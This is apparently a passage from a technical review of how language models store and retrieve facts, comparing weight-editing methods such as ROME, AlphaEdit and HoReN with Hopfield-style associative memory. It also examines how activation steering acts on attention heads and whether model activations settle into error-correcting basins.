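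Hu and colleagues also applied ROME to GPT-J repeatedly and found that its confidence in unrelated facts fell gradually until the model had forgotten them. This result fits the theory, but it would also fit almost any theory in which editing does damage. A much stronger test would be whether confidence fell most for the facts with the largest predicted leak, which they did not check. For example, the formula implies that editing the first layer to make French Mayakovsky's native language would also make it Bukovsky's. The paper states this but doesn't report trying it.

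They also expect interference to grow in proportion to the number of edits. But their leaks average zero, so interference would grow with the square root of that number unless the changes tend to point the same way. Measuring how damage grows could distinguish the two cases.

### When edited models collapse

Hu and colleagues report that ROME and its successor MEMIT severely degrade models after dozens or hundreds of edits. In tests from *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026), Llama 3 8B got only 17% of the new answers' tokens right after 100 ROME edits, and only 1% of its output tokens for unrelated questions stayed the same. An MLP layer in this model has 14,336 neurons, so the random-walk estimate of the accumulated leak from 100 edits is just 8%.

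Something besides ordinary leakage must therefore contribute to such an early collapse. The edits may share directions, or some changes may be far larger than others, since the formula doesn't limit the length of $v_* - Wk_*$. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes r-ROME, a rebuilt version of ROME that addresses the sudden collapse. Performance on other tasks still declines slowly as r-ROME edits accumulate, which is closer to what the leak formula predicts.

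MEMIT inserts many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. Let $K_0$ hold a sample of keys to preserve, $K_p$ the keys of earlier edits, and $K_1$ and $V_1$ the new keys and values. In the form that Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, give for sequential editing, MEMIT changes each matrix by

$$(V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^T\,(K_0K_0^T + K_pK_p^T + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

MEMIT balances errors on the new facts against errors on the old ones, whereas ROME fits the new fact exactly. For a first edit of a single fact, the change at another key divided by the change at the edited key is still $p_j$, with $C = K_0K_0^T$. MEMIT can therefore reduce such an edit's effect on other keys only by weakening the edit itself.

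### Editing in unused directions

AlphaEdit tries to remove the leak altogether. If a change $D$ satisfies $DK_0 = 0$, the matrix returns exactly what it did before for all the preserved keys. AlphaEdit enforces this with a matrix $P$ that keeps only the part of a vector perpendicular to those keys, and makes the change

$$(V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^TP\,(K_pK_p^TP + K_1K_1^TP + I)^{-1}$$

The leak from a first edit is then $k_*^TPk_j / k_*^TPk_*$, which is zero for every preserved key.

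The guarantee fails for keys that rely on a direction AlphaEdit treats as unused. Probably no direction is completely unused, because $K_0$ comes from 100,000 sampled facts and a key has at most some tens of thousands of dimensions, but AlphaEdit treats a direction as unused if the corresponding eigenvalue of $K_0K_0^T$ is below 0.01. In the earlier example with ten keys, treating $(0,1)$ as unused reduces the leak to the nine similar keys from 21% to zero, but increases the leak to the isolated key from 139% to 167%.

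The method nevertheless works much better than its predecessors for the first few thousand edits. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on CounterFact, with facts edited in sequence. Each figure is the percentage of prompts for which the model gives the desired answer a higher probability than the alternative, so guessing would score about 50. The first four rows come from Fang, Jiang and colleagues, and the last two from Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*.

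| Method | Edits | Edited prompts | Rephrased prompts | Nearby subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 2,000 | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 2,000 | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 2,000 | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 5,000 | 49.0 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 10,000 | 69.4 | 60.8 | 52.9 |

After 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit, the score for nearby subjects had dropped by more than 20 points, so the protection did not fully extend to the facts most similar to the edited ones. AlphaEdit's advantage over MEMIT also depends on the model. On GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.6% on the edited prompts after 2,000 edits, about the same as AlphaEdit.

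Suresh and Hariharan reproduced the main scores at 2,000 edits, but not the quality of the generated text, which was often incoherent. They could not determine whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this. At 5,000 edits, all four models they tested scored close to 50% on every measure in the table. They suggest that the edits may have used up the available directions. The algebra makes this plausible. Confining $N$ random edits to $m$ unused dimensions raises the typical leak between them from $\sqrt{N/d}$ to $\sqrt{N/m}$, unless the penalty for changing earlier edits prevents the increase.

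Suresh and Hariharan's other results fit this explanation less well. GPT-J recovered to 97.8% on the edited prompts at 10,000 edits, which is hard to reconcile with damage that only accumulates. They leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. General abilities declined too, though at different rates. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits.

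AlphaEdit also scored poorly on two newer models. After 2,000 edits, Gemma 2 2B preferred the new answer for only 45% of edited prompts. This model normalises the MLP output before adding it to the residual stream, so the change that reaches the stream is not the one AlphaEdit calculated. Phi-3 scored 49%, but it had scored 46% before editing, when it should have strongly preferred the true answers. The problem may therefore be with the test rather than the edits.

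### Storing edits outside the weights

HoReN keeps edits from interfering with each other by leaving the model's weights unchanged and storing each edit as a separate entry attached to one layer. It is one of the few editing methods that use the modern Hopfield update directly.

Each entry has a key and a value. The key is the average of the layer's input vectors over the last part of the prompt (usually 60% of its tokens), rescaled to length 1. The value is a vector trained to produce the new answer. When a prompt arrives, HoReN computes a query $q$ in the same way and applies one small Hopfield step:

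$$q \leftarrow \text{normalise}\big(0.9\,q + 0.1\,q_{\text{new}}\big), \qquad q_{\text{new}} = \text{normalise}\big(K\,\text{softmax}(20\,K^Tq)\big)$$

where the columns of $K$ are the stored keys. It then finds the key with the highest cosine to the query. If the cosine exceeds a threshold, HoReN adds that entry's value to the layer's output at the last prompt token. Otherwise the model runs as usual.

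Fang, Xie and Ran made 50,000 edits to Llama 3.1 8B with HoReN. The model still produced over 99% of the target tokens for the edited questions and over 91% for rephrased ones, and 89% of its output tokens for unrelated questions stayed the same. With AlphaEdit, only 3% of those tokens stayed the same after 5,000 edits. On a harder benchmark whose control questions share subjects with the edits, HoReN scored 75% on rephrased questions and left 65% of the control output unchanged after 1,000 edits.

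In an ablation with 1,000 edits, a lookup by Euclidean distance answered only 7% of rephrased questions correctly. Rescaling the vectors and comparing cosines raised this to 33%, and adding the Hopfield step raised it to 93%. The Hopfield step may have helped mostly by effectively loosening the match threshold. It mixes nine parts of the query with one part of another vector of equal length, which can turn the query by at most 6.4 degrees. The threshold was a cosine of 0.85, so any prompt that passed only because of this step must already have had a cosine of at least 0.79 with the chosen key. An ordinary cosine lookup with a threshold of 0.79 would also have accepted these prompts, though perhaps along with more unrelated ones. The ablation kept the threshold fixed, so it did not test this.

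More Hopfield steps made the results worse. The share of unchanged output on unrelated questions fell from about 95% with two steps to 60% with four, and to about 7% with eight or more. The theory does explain this drop, because repeated updates pull every query towards the stored patterns, including queries that match none of them. An edit memory therefore has to stop updating early, or it will respond to unrelated queries too.

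TANSAR stores edits in a separate linear memory instead, so an edit is easy to remove by subtracting its outer product. Removal also changes every other readout in proportion to the cosine between its key and the deleted key, exactly as the leak formula predicts. In a test with 1,024 stored pairs and correlated keys, the median change was 1.8%, but the readout for the key most similar to the deleted one changed by 16.1% on average.

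Abdulla and colleagues compared linear and modern Hopfield retrieval on the same keys. They built an artificial network of about 3,000 facts, added 450 edits that contradicted some of them, and asked questions that required two to four lookups in a row. TANSAR selects a chain of facts, checks it against explicit rules, and reads out only the facts on that chain.

| Retrieval method | Correct, old facts kept | Correct, old facts deleted |
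|---|---|---|
| Linear memory, full readout | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Modern Hopfield, $\beta = 1$ | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Modern Hopfield, $\beta = 8$ | 76.1% | 100% |
| Modern Hopfield, $\beta = 128$ | 78.2% | 100% |
| TANSAR, with rules | 99.5% | not tested |

The softmax removes the crosstalk that ruins the linear readout if $\beta$ is high enough. But it can't separate an old fact from its replacement, because the two have nearly identical keys, and raising $\beta$ from 8 to 128 hardly helped. TANSAR needs its rules for the same reason. Without them, the share of its answers that relied on a replaced fact rose from 0.5% to 25.1%.

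HoReN and TANSAR show that associative memory is a useful design for storing edits. But both keep their memories outside the model's weights, so their results do not show that the model itself stores facts this way.

### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

Meng and colleagues took the success of ROME as evidence for their account of storage. When they tried edits at different tokens and layers of GPT-2 XL, the edits worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, where causal tracing had also found strong effects. They concluded that they understood both where the model stores facts and how. *Memory in Large Language Models* credits them with proving that facts are stored in modules that can be edited locally.

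*Does Localization Inform Editing?* challenged this inference by showing that causal tracing does not predict which layer is best to edit. The paper points out that a successful edit in a location suggested by tracing does not show whether edits work better where tracing finds a stronger effect, whether that location is necessary, or whether another would work better.

The two findings can both be true. Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts, and these averages can peak in similar layers even if the tracing result for a particular fact is a poor guide to where to edit it. One could also defend tracing by pointing out that it is meant to find states the model normally relies on to recall a fact, whereas an edit can work anywhere it can override the answer.

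That defence weakens the argument that a successful edit shows where a fact was stored, and so does the algebra. The rank-one formula makes $\hat W k_* = v_*$ true for any matrix, whether or not it stored the original fact. For the edit to work, the key must be similar across wordings and distinct from the keys of other subjects, and the later layers must turn $v_*$ into the new answer. These conditions don't require the matrix to have stored the old fact, and the edit may leave a copy of that fact elsewhere.

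Editing methods work at very different layers. For Llama 3 8B, Fang, Xie and Ran used layer 5 for ROME, layers 4 to 8 for AlphaEdit and layer 29 for HoReN. AlphaEdit and HoReN both produced at least 98% of the target tokens after 1,000 edits, even though AlphaEdit changes early layers and HoReN adds vectors near the end of the network. The leak formula would provide a better test of storage than edit success, because it predicts which other facts should change and by how much. If those predictions held in one layer but not in others, that would be evidence about where the model stores its facts.

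### Why logical consequences lie outside the algebra

If the Space Needle moved from Seattle to Paris, it would also be in France, and a visitor from London could reach it by train. Researchers call these further changes ripple effects. Abdulla and colleagues cite 2024 studies by Cohen, Hua and their colleagues, which found that editing a fact in a model often fails to update logically dependent facts and the model's answers to questions that take several steps.

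The leak formula shows why we shouldn't expect a linear memory to produce these changes by itself. An edit adds a multiple of the same vector, $v_* - Wk_*$, to every readout. For this edit, that vector roughly replaces Seattle with Paris, but changing the country from the United States to France requires a different vector. The amount is also wrong, since the leak depends on how similar two keys are, not on whether one fact implies the other. Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 can have the same key in an early layer without a fact about one implying anything about the other.

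Facts about the same subject are a special case because ROME computes its key from text that ends with the subject, so the key contains no information about what follows the subject in the prompt. Every question about the Space Needle, including its height and architect, therefore receives nearly the whole change. Whether the model then answers "France" when asked for the country depends on how its later layers process the new vector. The search for that vector only required the model to output the new city and keep its description of what the Space Needle is.

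A model may still work out some consequences as it runs. Asked for the mayor of the city where the Space Needle stands, it could first retrieve "Paris" and then use a later layer to look up the mayor of Paris. The edit would carry over if the first lookup passed through the edited matrix, but not if the model had learned the full answer as a separate fact or looked up the mayor in a layer before the edit. Reversed questions, such as which landmarks are in Paris, use the key for Paris, which the edit did not target.

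Methods that handle ripple effects therefore supplement the memory with other mechanisms. GLAME uses a knowledge graph to find facts that an edit changes indirectly. MeLLo stores edits as text and has the model break a question into steps and check the answer to each step against the stored edits.

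## Does the comparison predict how a model responds to steering?

The attention formula predicts that adding a vector to a head's query will shift its attention weights from one key to another along an S-shaped curve. Researchers have measured this shift's contribution to ordinary steering in only one behaviour, where it caused only a small part of the effect. The attractor picture goes further and predicts that a model will undo small perturbations but change abruptly under larger ones. Experiments on trained models have found signs of this, but the researchers attribute it mainly to MLP layers, which the identity between attention and Hopfield retrieval does not cover.

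Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations as it runs. To make a model write in Chinese, for example, a researcher can take its average activation on Chinese text, subtract its average activation on English text, and use the difference as the vector. The researcher usually chooses the strength, the number that multiplies the vector, by trial and error. Too little strength has no effect, and too much makes the output incoherent.

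### Pushing a query

Suppose we add a vector $s$ to a head's query and leave its keys alone. The logit of key $j$ changes by $\beta\, s\cdot k_j$. The new weights are

$$p_j' = \frac{p_j\, e^{\beta\, s\cdot k_j}}{\sum_i p_i\, e^{\beta\, s\cdot k_i}}$$

A shift that is the same for every key cancels, so the push matters only if it overlaps more with some keys than with others. With two competing keys and a push of length $a$ along a unit vector $u$, the weights obey

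$$\ln\frac{p_1'}{p_2'} = \beta\, q\cdot(k_1-k_2) + \beta a\, u\cdot(k_1-k_2)$$

The right-hand side changes in proportion to $a$, so the weight $p_1'$ follows an S-curve. The weights are equal at the value of $a$ where the two terms cancel. The inverse temperature $\beta$ does not affect that value, but it determines how abruptly the weights switch.

We can illustrate this with the earlier example, which has the patterns $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$, the query $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $\beta = 8$. We push the query along $(-1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, the direction from the first pattern to the second.

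| Push $a$ | First pattern's weight after one attention step | Where repeated Hopfield updates lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | first pattern |
| 0.10 | 0.62 | first pattern |
| 0.14 | 0.50 | boundary |
| 0.20 | 0.34 | second pattern |
| 0.50 | 0.02 | second pattern |

One attention step can amplify a small push that repeated updates would remove completely. A push of 0.10 moves the head's average of the keys by 0.31. A small push has little effect on a head only if one key scores far higher than the others. For example, when the query starts at $(1,0)$, a push of 0.3 in the same direction leaves 99% of the weight on the first pattern.

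Whether a push can be too strong depends on its direction. Along $(-1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, the second pattern keeps the largest weight however strong the push is. Along $(-1,0)$, the second pattern has the largest weight for pushes between 0.2 and 1.4, and the third does beyond that. A strong enough push makes a head attend to whichever key overlaps most with the steering vector, regardless of what the original query matched.

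*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) derives the same logit shift and measures the damage it does. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention. Steering the queries often moved attention away from these tokens, more so as the steering got stronger. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 75.2% to 22.5%. In one case, the steered model wrote that the problem did not give the price of a pizza, although it did.

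They then used the formula to repair the damage. In the 20% of heads most at risk, they removed from the steering vector the main directions that separate the most attended keys from the rest. Accuracy on the maths problems recovered to 66.6%, and over 95% of the steering effect remained. When they instead removed the main directions in which any of the keys differ, steering largely stopped working. The formula implies this too, because a vector added only to the query can affect the output only through differences between keys.

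Query steering also weakened in long prompts. When the researchers steered the model to put its answers in quotation marks, it complied 88.5% of the time in 1,000-token prompts but only 36.4% of the time in 16,000-token prompts. Dilution is a possible reason, since steering adds a fixed amount to a key's logit, while the lead a key needs to hold a given share of attention grows with the logarithm of the number of keys.

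### Pushing the whole residual stream

Most steering adds a vector $r$ to the residual stream rather than to the queries, often at every position. If we ignore normalisation and position encodings, the query then gains $W_Q r$, every key gains $W_K r$ and every value gains $W_V r$. The score of key $j$, before multiplication by $\beta$, becomes

$$(q + W_Q r)\cdot(k_j + W_K r) = q\cdot k_j + (W_Q r)\cdot k_j + \big[\,q\cdot W_K r + (W_Q r)\cdot (W_K r)\,\big]$$

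The terms in brackets are the same for every key, so they cancel in the softmax. Since the weights add up to one, the head's average of values is

$$\sum_j p_j'\,(v_j + W_V r) = \sum_j p_j'\, v_j + W_V r$$

Only two effects are left: the query push from before and a constant shift of the values.

Steering only some of the positions adds a third effect, because only their keys change. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) shows that the attention weights then stay the same only if the query has no overlap with $W_K r$. How much of the steering vector reaches the output also depends on how much attention the steered positions receive. If a head divides its attention between two positions in the ratio 1 to 3, steering only the first takes four times the strength to add as much to the output through the values as steering both.

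In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared the two effects of steering every position. They tested three chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using vectors that control whether the model refuses a request. Freezing all attention weights at their unsteered levels reduced the effect of steering by 9% on average. Freezing the value vectors instead reduced it by 64%, and removing just the direct shift $W_V r$ reduced it by 47%. For this behaviour at least, the S-curve in the attention weights contributes little. The direct shift is proportional to the steering strength, so it has no threshold.

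Normalisation complicates this at high strengths. Each layer rescales the residual stream before its heads use it, so a stronger steering vector makes up more of the rescaled vector at every position. The differences between tokens, and therefore between their scores, shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the strength. A very strong vector added to the residual stream should therefore spread a head's attention out, whereas one added only to the query concentrates it on one key.

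### What attractors would add

The exact size of a push to a Hopfield network's state doesn't matter as long as the state ends up in the intended pattern's basin. A push that carries the state past that basin into another one fails to retrieve the pattern.

The energy can be used to identify in advance some pushes that won't change where a state settles. *Basin-Preserving Discretizations of Modern Hopfield Retrieval Dynamics* (2026) defines an energy cell as a connected region around an attractor in which the energy stays below a chosen level. If the level is low enough, the cell contains no other stationary point, so a state that descends without leaving the cell can only settle at that attractor. States outside the cell may also settle there. In the three-pattern example, the lowest point on the ridge between the first two patterns is $(0.5, 0.5)$, with an energy of −0.34. The unsteered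 query has a higher energy, −0.32, so it lies outside the first pattern's cell, but repeated updates take it to the first pattern.

A transformer doesn't have to behave like this, because it has no joint energy. Researchers therefore have to test the attractor predictions directly, and a sudden change in a model's output is not enough to show an attractor. Suppose steering only added a constant vector just before the model computes its next-token probabilities. The log-odds of any two tokens would change in proportion to the steering strength, and the probability of one against the other would follow an S-curve without any attractor. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses how next-token probabilities depend on steering strength, and describes a range in which off-target tokens are already becoming less likely while target tokens are still becoming more likely. A better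 way to test for attractors is to examine what happens to the vectors inside the model.

### Stable regions and plateaus

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, ran such a test. They took the activations of two prompts after the first layer, at the last token, and replaced one with the other in 50 small steps:

$$A + \alpha(B-A), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

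At each step they measured how far the residual stream after the last layer had moved. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in" instead of "very". The final stream hardly changed at first, jumped near the middle, and hardly changed after that.

The researchers repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In randomly initialised models, the output changed almost in proportion to $\alpha$. The jump became sharper with training and was sharper in larger models. Models therefore learn these regions. Softmax and normalisation do not produce them on their own, since a random model has both. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

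For similar prompts, by contrast, the output changed at a steady rate as the activation moved from "a cloud of mist" to "a cloud of dust". The researchers take this as a sign that both activations lie in one stable region. If that region were the basin of a single attractor, the later layers would erase the difference between the two words. The steady change shows that at least part of the difference survives, so a stable region does not draw all its activations to one point as a Hopfield basin does. This makes sense because a language model needs to retain which word it has just read.

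An activation plateau is the flat stretch around an activation. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) point out that a steering vector would have little effect if it kept the activation within its plateau. Plateaus seem to be specific to activations that the model produces itself. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many candidate features. They found plateaus around real activations but not around the artificial ones.

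### Are plateaus narrower along meaningful directions?

A useful error-correcting mechanism has to remove noise without removing information. This is harder if models represent more features than they have dimensions, as many researchers believe, because the features then overlap and each active feature adds a little noise to the others. A network that corrects this noise should respond more to a push along a single feature than to an equally strong push along a mixture of features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*.

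They rotated an activation after layer 2 towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, and recorded the angle at which a late layer's response crossed a threshold. They did this for pairs of directions and for mixtures of the two. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the parts of the push along each direction, measured in units of the push that breaks the plateau in that direction alone. The points where the plateau breaks then fit the curve

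$$x_1^{\,p} + x_2^{\,p} = 1$$

If $p = 2$, the curve is part of a circle, and a mixture breaks the plateau at the same length as a pure push. If $p$ is larger, a mixture must be longer than a pure push to break the plateau. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Type of direction | Mean exponent $p$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
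| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Found by searching for the largest downstream effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Difference between randomly paired texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Main directions of variation in the activations | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The directions from randomly paired texts are the most informative control, because they differ from the contrastive ones only in lacking a shared concept. The contrastive result held in six models from different families, with a typical exponent of about 2.3. It also held for other layers, thresholds and measures of the response. When the researchers gradually rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily to 2.

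The effect is real but small. An even mixture has to be longer than a pure push by a factor of $2^{1/2-1/p}$, which is about 1.05 for $p = 2.3$. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true exponent is probably higher, because contrastive directions only approximate a model's features. In a small artificial network with known features, they measured exponents of 3 to 3.4 along the true features, and 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to those features. However, early attempts to find features by searching for high exponents failed, so a high exponent does not show that a direction is a feature.

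There is an interesting parallel with dense associative memory. The researchers model the response to a push $v$ as a function of

$$\sum_i w_i\,|f_i\cdot v|^p$$

where $f_i$ are the feature directions and $w_i$ their weights. This has the same form as an energy with stored patterns $f_i$ and interaction function $x^p$. With $p = 2$ it is a quadratic function, which cannot single out more directions than there are dimensions, and the quadratic energy of the 1982 network limits its capacity in a similar way. But the prediction came from work on how networks compute with overlapping features, and the experiment measured the size of a response, not an energy. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also allow that plateaus might reflect broad basins, or a pull back towards the usual range of activations, without any correction of individual features.

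### Steering from one basin to another

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped the space around activations in more detail and used the map to choose steering strengths. Starting from an activation $x$, they moved along a circle centred on the origin, so that the length of the vector stayed the same:

$$\gamma(\theta) = \lVert x\rVert\,(\hat{x}\cos\theta + u\sin\theta)$$

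Here $\hat{x}$ is $x$ rescaled to length 1 and $u$ is a direction perpendicular to it. They sent every point on the circle through a block of layers and measured how fast the output moved as $\theta$ changed. The layers keep nearby activations relatively close together where this speed is low and pull them apart where it is high.

On a circle through two natural activations, each lay in its own region of low speed, with a barrier of high speed between them. The controls were artificial activations, with one set matching the mean and covariance of natural activations and another made by shuffling each coordinate among natural activations. Pairs of artificial activations generally shared one region without a barrier. Barrier height distinguished natural from artificial pairs with an AUC of 0.94 or more in all three models tested. The difference appeared over several layers, and speed after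 a single layer did not differ significantly.

Artificial activations also seemed to become more natural as they passed through the model. At many layers they shrank, while natural activations typically grew. Over successive layers, however, their growth rate approached that of natural activations. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction spread over many layers.

They call the low-speed regions attracting basins, but low speed alone does not show attraction in Hopfield's sense. The probe compares how much the layers stretch different regions, so two activations in a basin may still end up further apart than they started, though they spread less than activations on a barrier.

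The steering experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and steering vectors that ran from one language's average activation to another's. English, Greek and Chinese activations fell into three separate basins, and the English basin was the largest. If steering works by moving an activation into another basin, the best strength should differ from token to token, and steering too weakly or too strongly should fail. The adaptive method therefore set the strength for each token so that the activation landed at the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring basin.

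The researchers compared this method with the plain difference between the averages, with a single strength tuned on 1,000 activations, and with an oracle that picked the best of many strengths for each token. They tested each method on 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages. The table shows how often the model's most probable next token was Chinese, and how often it clearly belonged to another language. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, could belong to either.

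| Strength | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other pages | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, other pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 59.2% | 58.6% | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Tuned | 68.1% | 74.8% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 77.9% | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Oracle | 79.1% | 82.4% | 4.4% | 3.9% |

The adaptive method beat the tuned strength on every measure, and needed tuning only for a fallback used on fewer than 0.5% of tokens. Its advantage was larger on the other web pages, where the tuned strength had to generalise from Wikipedia. It closed only about a tenth of the gap between the tuned strength and the oracle on Wikipedia, and about 40% on the other pages. Measured by the total probability of Chinese tokens, it came closer, within 2.5 percentage points of the oracle on Wikipedia and 0.8 on the other pages.

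The map of basins gives some information about how strongly to steer, but it leaves out much of what determines the best strength. The result also doesn't require attractors in the strict sense, because any response that levels off has a flat stretch, and the middle of that stretch is a safe target. The experiment covers only one pair of languages and single next tokens, so it doesn't show how well the method works for whole texts or for behaviours that are harder to detect than a change of script.

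### Where the error correction happens

Finlayson and colleagues attribute the error correction mainly to MLP layers, based on their own observations and those of Shinkle and Heimersheim. To isolate the MLP layers, they ran some experiments without context, so that each token could attend only to itself and to a marker at the start. The activations grew in a similar pattern with and without context, and the English and Chinese basins appeared even without it. An attention head has at most two keys when the context is removed, so it has almost nothing to retrieve.

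This is a serious problem for explaining the basins by the Hopfield identity, in which the attractors come from the keys of the current text. If the basins remain when those keys are gone, they must have another source. The results on refusal are also evidence against this explanation, since steering worked almost as well with frozen attention weights.

Attention could still contribute in other cases. Shinkle argues in an online comment that softmax can naturally produce plateau-like effects, because a key whose score is far below the others keeps a weight near zero even as its score changes. This flat end of the S-curve would hold the attention weights steady, but it would not pull a disturbed activation back, and the constant shift $W_V r$ would pass through the head unchanged.

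An explanation based on the MLP layers can draw on the key-value model of weight memory, in which a neuron responds to a familiar pattern by writing a fixed vector. Such a neuron could cause later layers to receive similar vectors for many slightly different inputs. But ordinary MLP layers have no Hopfield-type energy to guarantee attractors, so any basins they produce would have to arise some other way.

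### Basins without an energy

A network can have basins of attraction without an energy function. In *Pseudo-likelihood produces associative memories able to generalize, even for asymmetric couplings* (2025), D'Amico, Bocchi and colleagues trained networks in which each unit learns to predict its value from the values of the others. With a small training set, the training patterns became attractors, with larger basins than any classical Hopfield learning rule produces. This worked even when the connections between units were asymmetric, so that the usual energy function did not exist.

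*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) proposes defining associative memory by its basins, without requiring an energy. Under this definition, transformers could be associative memories even though they lack a joint energy. Pham tested the idea on diffusion models for text, which repeatedly revise a whole corrupted sequence. When the training set was small, the models restored corrupted training sentences but not new ones. As the training set grew, the basins around training sentences shrank and those around unseen sentences expanded, until the models restored both equally reliably.

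Pham notes that today's language models also learn by predicting parts of a text from other parts. But a diffusion model applies the same network to the same sequence many times, so we can watch a corrupted sentence return to its original. A chatbot's transformer predicts each token only from earlier ones and sends each activation once through a series of different layers, so a basin there can only mean a set of activations that lead to nearly the same output.

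In the three-pattern example, the stored patterns and the query were enough to calculate that the switch would happen at a push of 0.14. Without an energy, or some other formula for the boundary, the attractor view predicts that a boundary exists but not where it is, so Finlayson and colleagues had to send many trial activations through the model to find it.

### Recovery in the generated text

A model can also recover from steering after it has started to write about the wrong topic. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and technical topics while steering the models towards unrelated concepts at every generated token. In one example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability and steered it towards body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying, then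 wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly correct explanation, even though the steering was still active.

The 70-billion-parameter model corrected itself successfully in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses, and four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, none of the models restarted an answer in 7,892 trials. Self-correction was most common in a narrow range of steering strengths. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering made the text too repetitive for the model to recover.

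Here the model changes course after the push has produced off-topic text and that text has become part of its input. An attractor inside the model would instead correct the error within a single forward pass, removing the push before it affected the next token, so the off-topic text would never appear.

McKenzie and colleagues ran two control experiments to separate what triggers a correction from what keeps the text on topic afterwards. In the first, they gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering. It corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. In comparable steered runs, the model corrected itself in only 2–3% of cases, and about half of those corrections succeeded. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a correction, and steering makes one less likely.

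The second experiment used 447 cases to measure how relevant the steered text was after different beginnings. The average score was 8.7 with no prepared beginning, 30.4 after an on-topic passage written without steering, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction might explain the rest, or the correction might activate an internal mechanism that resists the steering. Switching off 26 sparse autoencoder features associated with self-correction made restarts 25% less common, so these features play some part in starting a correction.

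If the Hopfield identity matters here, it matters through context memory. Every token the model writes adds a new key to each head, so a phrase such as "I made a mistake" changes what later queries can retrieve. Because the set of stored patterns grows during the recovery, no single energy landscape describes all of it. The experiment also counted only explicit restarts, so the 3.8% figure excludes any cases where the layers counteracted the steering before it affected the text.

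## Are models built to minimise an energy easier to interpret?

Models built to minimise an energy are easier to describe mathematically, but their designers have not shown that they are easier to interpret. The papers that introduce these models do not test whether anyone can locate a fact, predict the effect of an edit or explain an error better in them than in a standard transformer.

Researchers who build such models choose an energy first and derive the layers from its gradient, instead of looking for one in an existing model. Xu and colleagues did this for one token in a fixed context. Most of the models below also apply one block repeatedly, so every step descends the same energy.

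### The Energy Transformer

Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Transformer*, trained a model of this kind to complete images. It cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, turns each patch into a token, and replaces half of the tokens with a placeholder. A single block then updates all the tokens again and again, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. The energy has two parts:

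$$E = -\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\ln\sum_{j\neq i} e^{\beta\, q_{hi}\cdot k_{hj}} \;-\; \sum_i\sum_m F(\xi_m\cdot \hat x_i)$$

Here $h$ runs over the heads, $\hat x_i$ is the normalised token $i$, and each $\xi_m$ is a learned memory. The first part is low when each patch's query matches the keys of a few other patches. The second is low when each patch resembles some of the memories.

Gradient descent on the first part of the energy gives attention with tied weights, plus the term for a token's role as a key. An image model can include this term because it has no causal mask. Gradient descent on the second part gives an MLP layer with tied weights. Hoover and colleagues prove that the total energy never rises in continuous time. The trained model approximates the continuous dynamics with a fixed number of steps, such as 12.

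Hoover and colleagues argue that their model is interpretable because its tokens stay in a space that the decoder can read throughout, so a researcher can display any token, weight or update as an image patch. Displayed this way, the memories looked like the patterns that image networks usually learn. In early steps, nearly all the signal to the hidden patches came from attention, which brought in information from the visible ones. In later steps, it came from the memories, which sharpened the picture.

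Much of this convenience does not depend on the energy. A standard transformer also adds every update to one residual stream, and researchers already translate that stream's vectors into words. The tied weights do help, because one picture shows both what a memory responds to and what it writes, while an ordinary MLP neuron needs two pictures.

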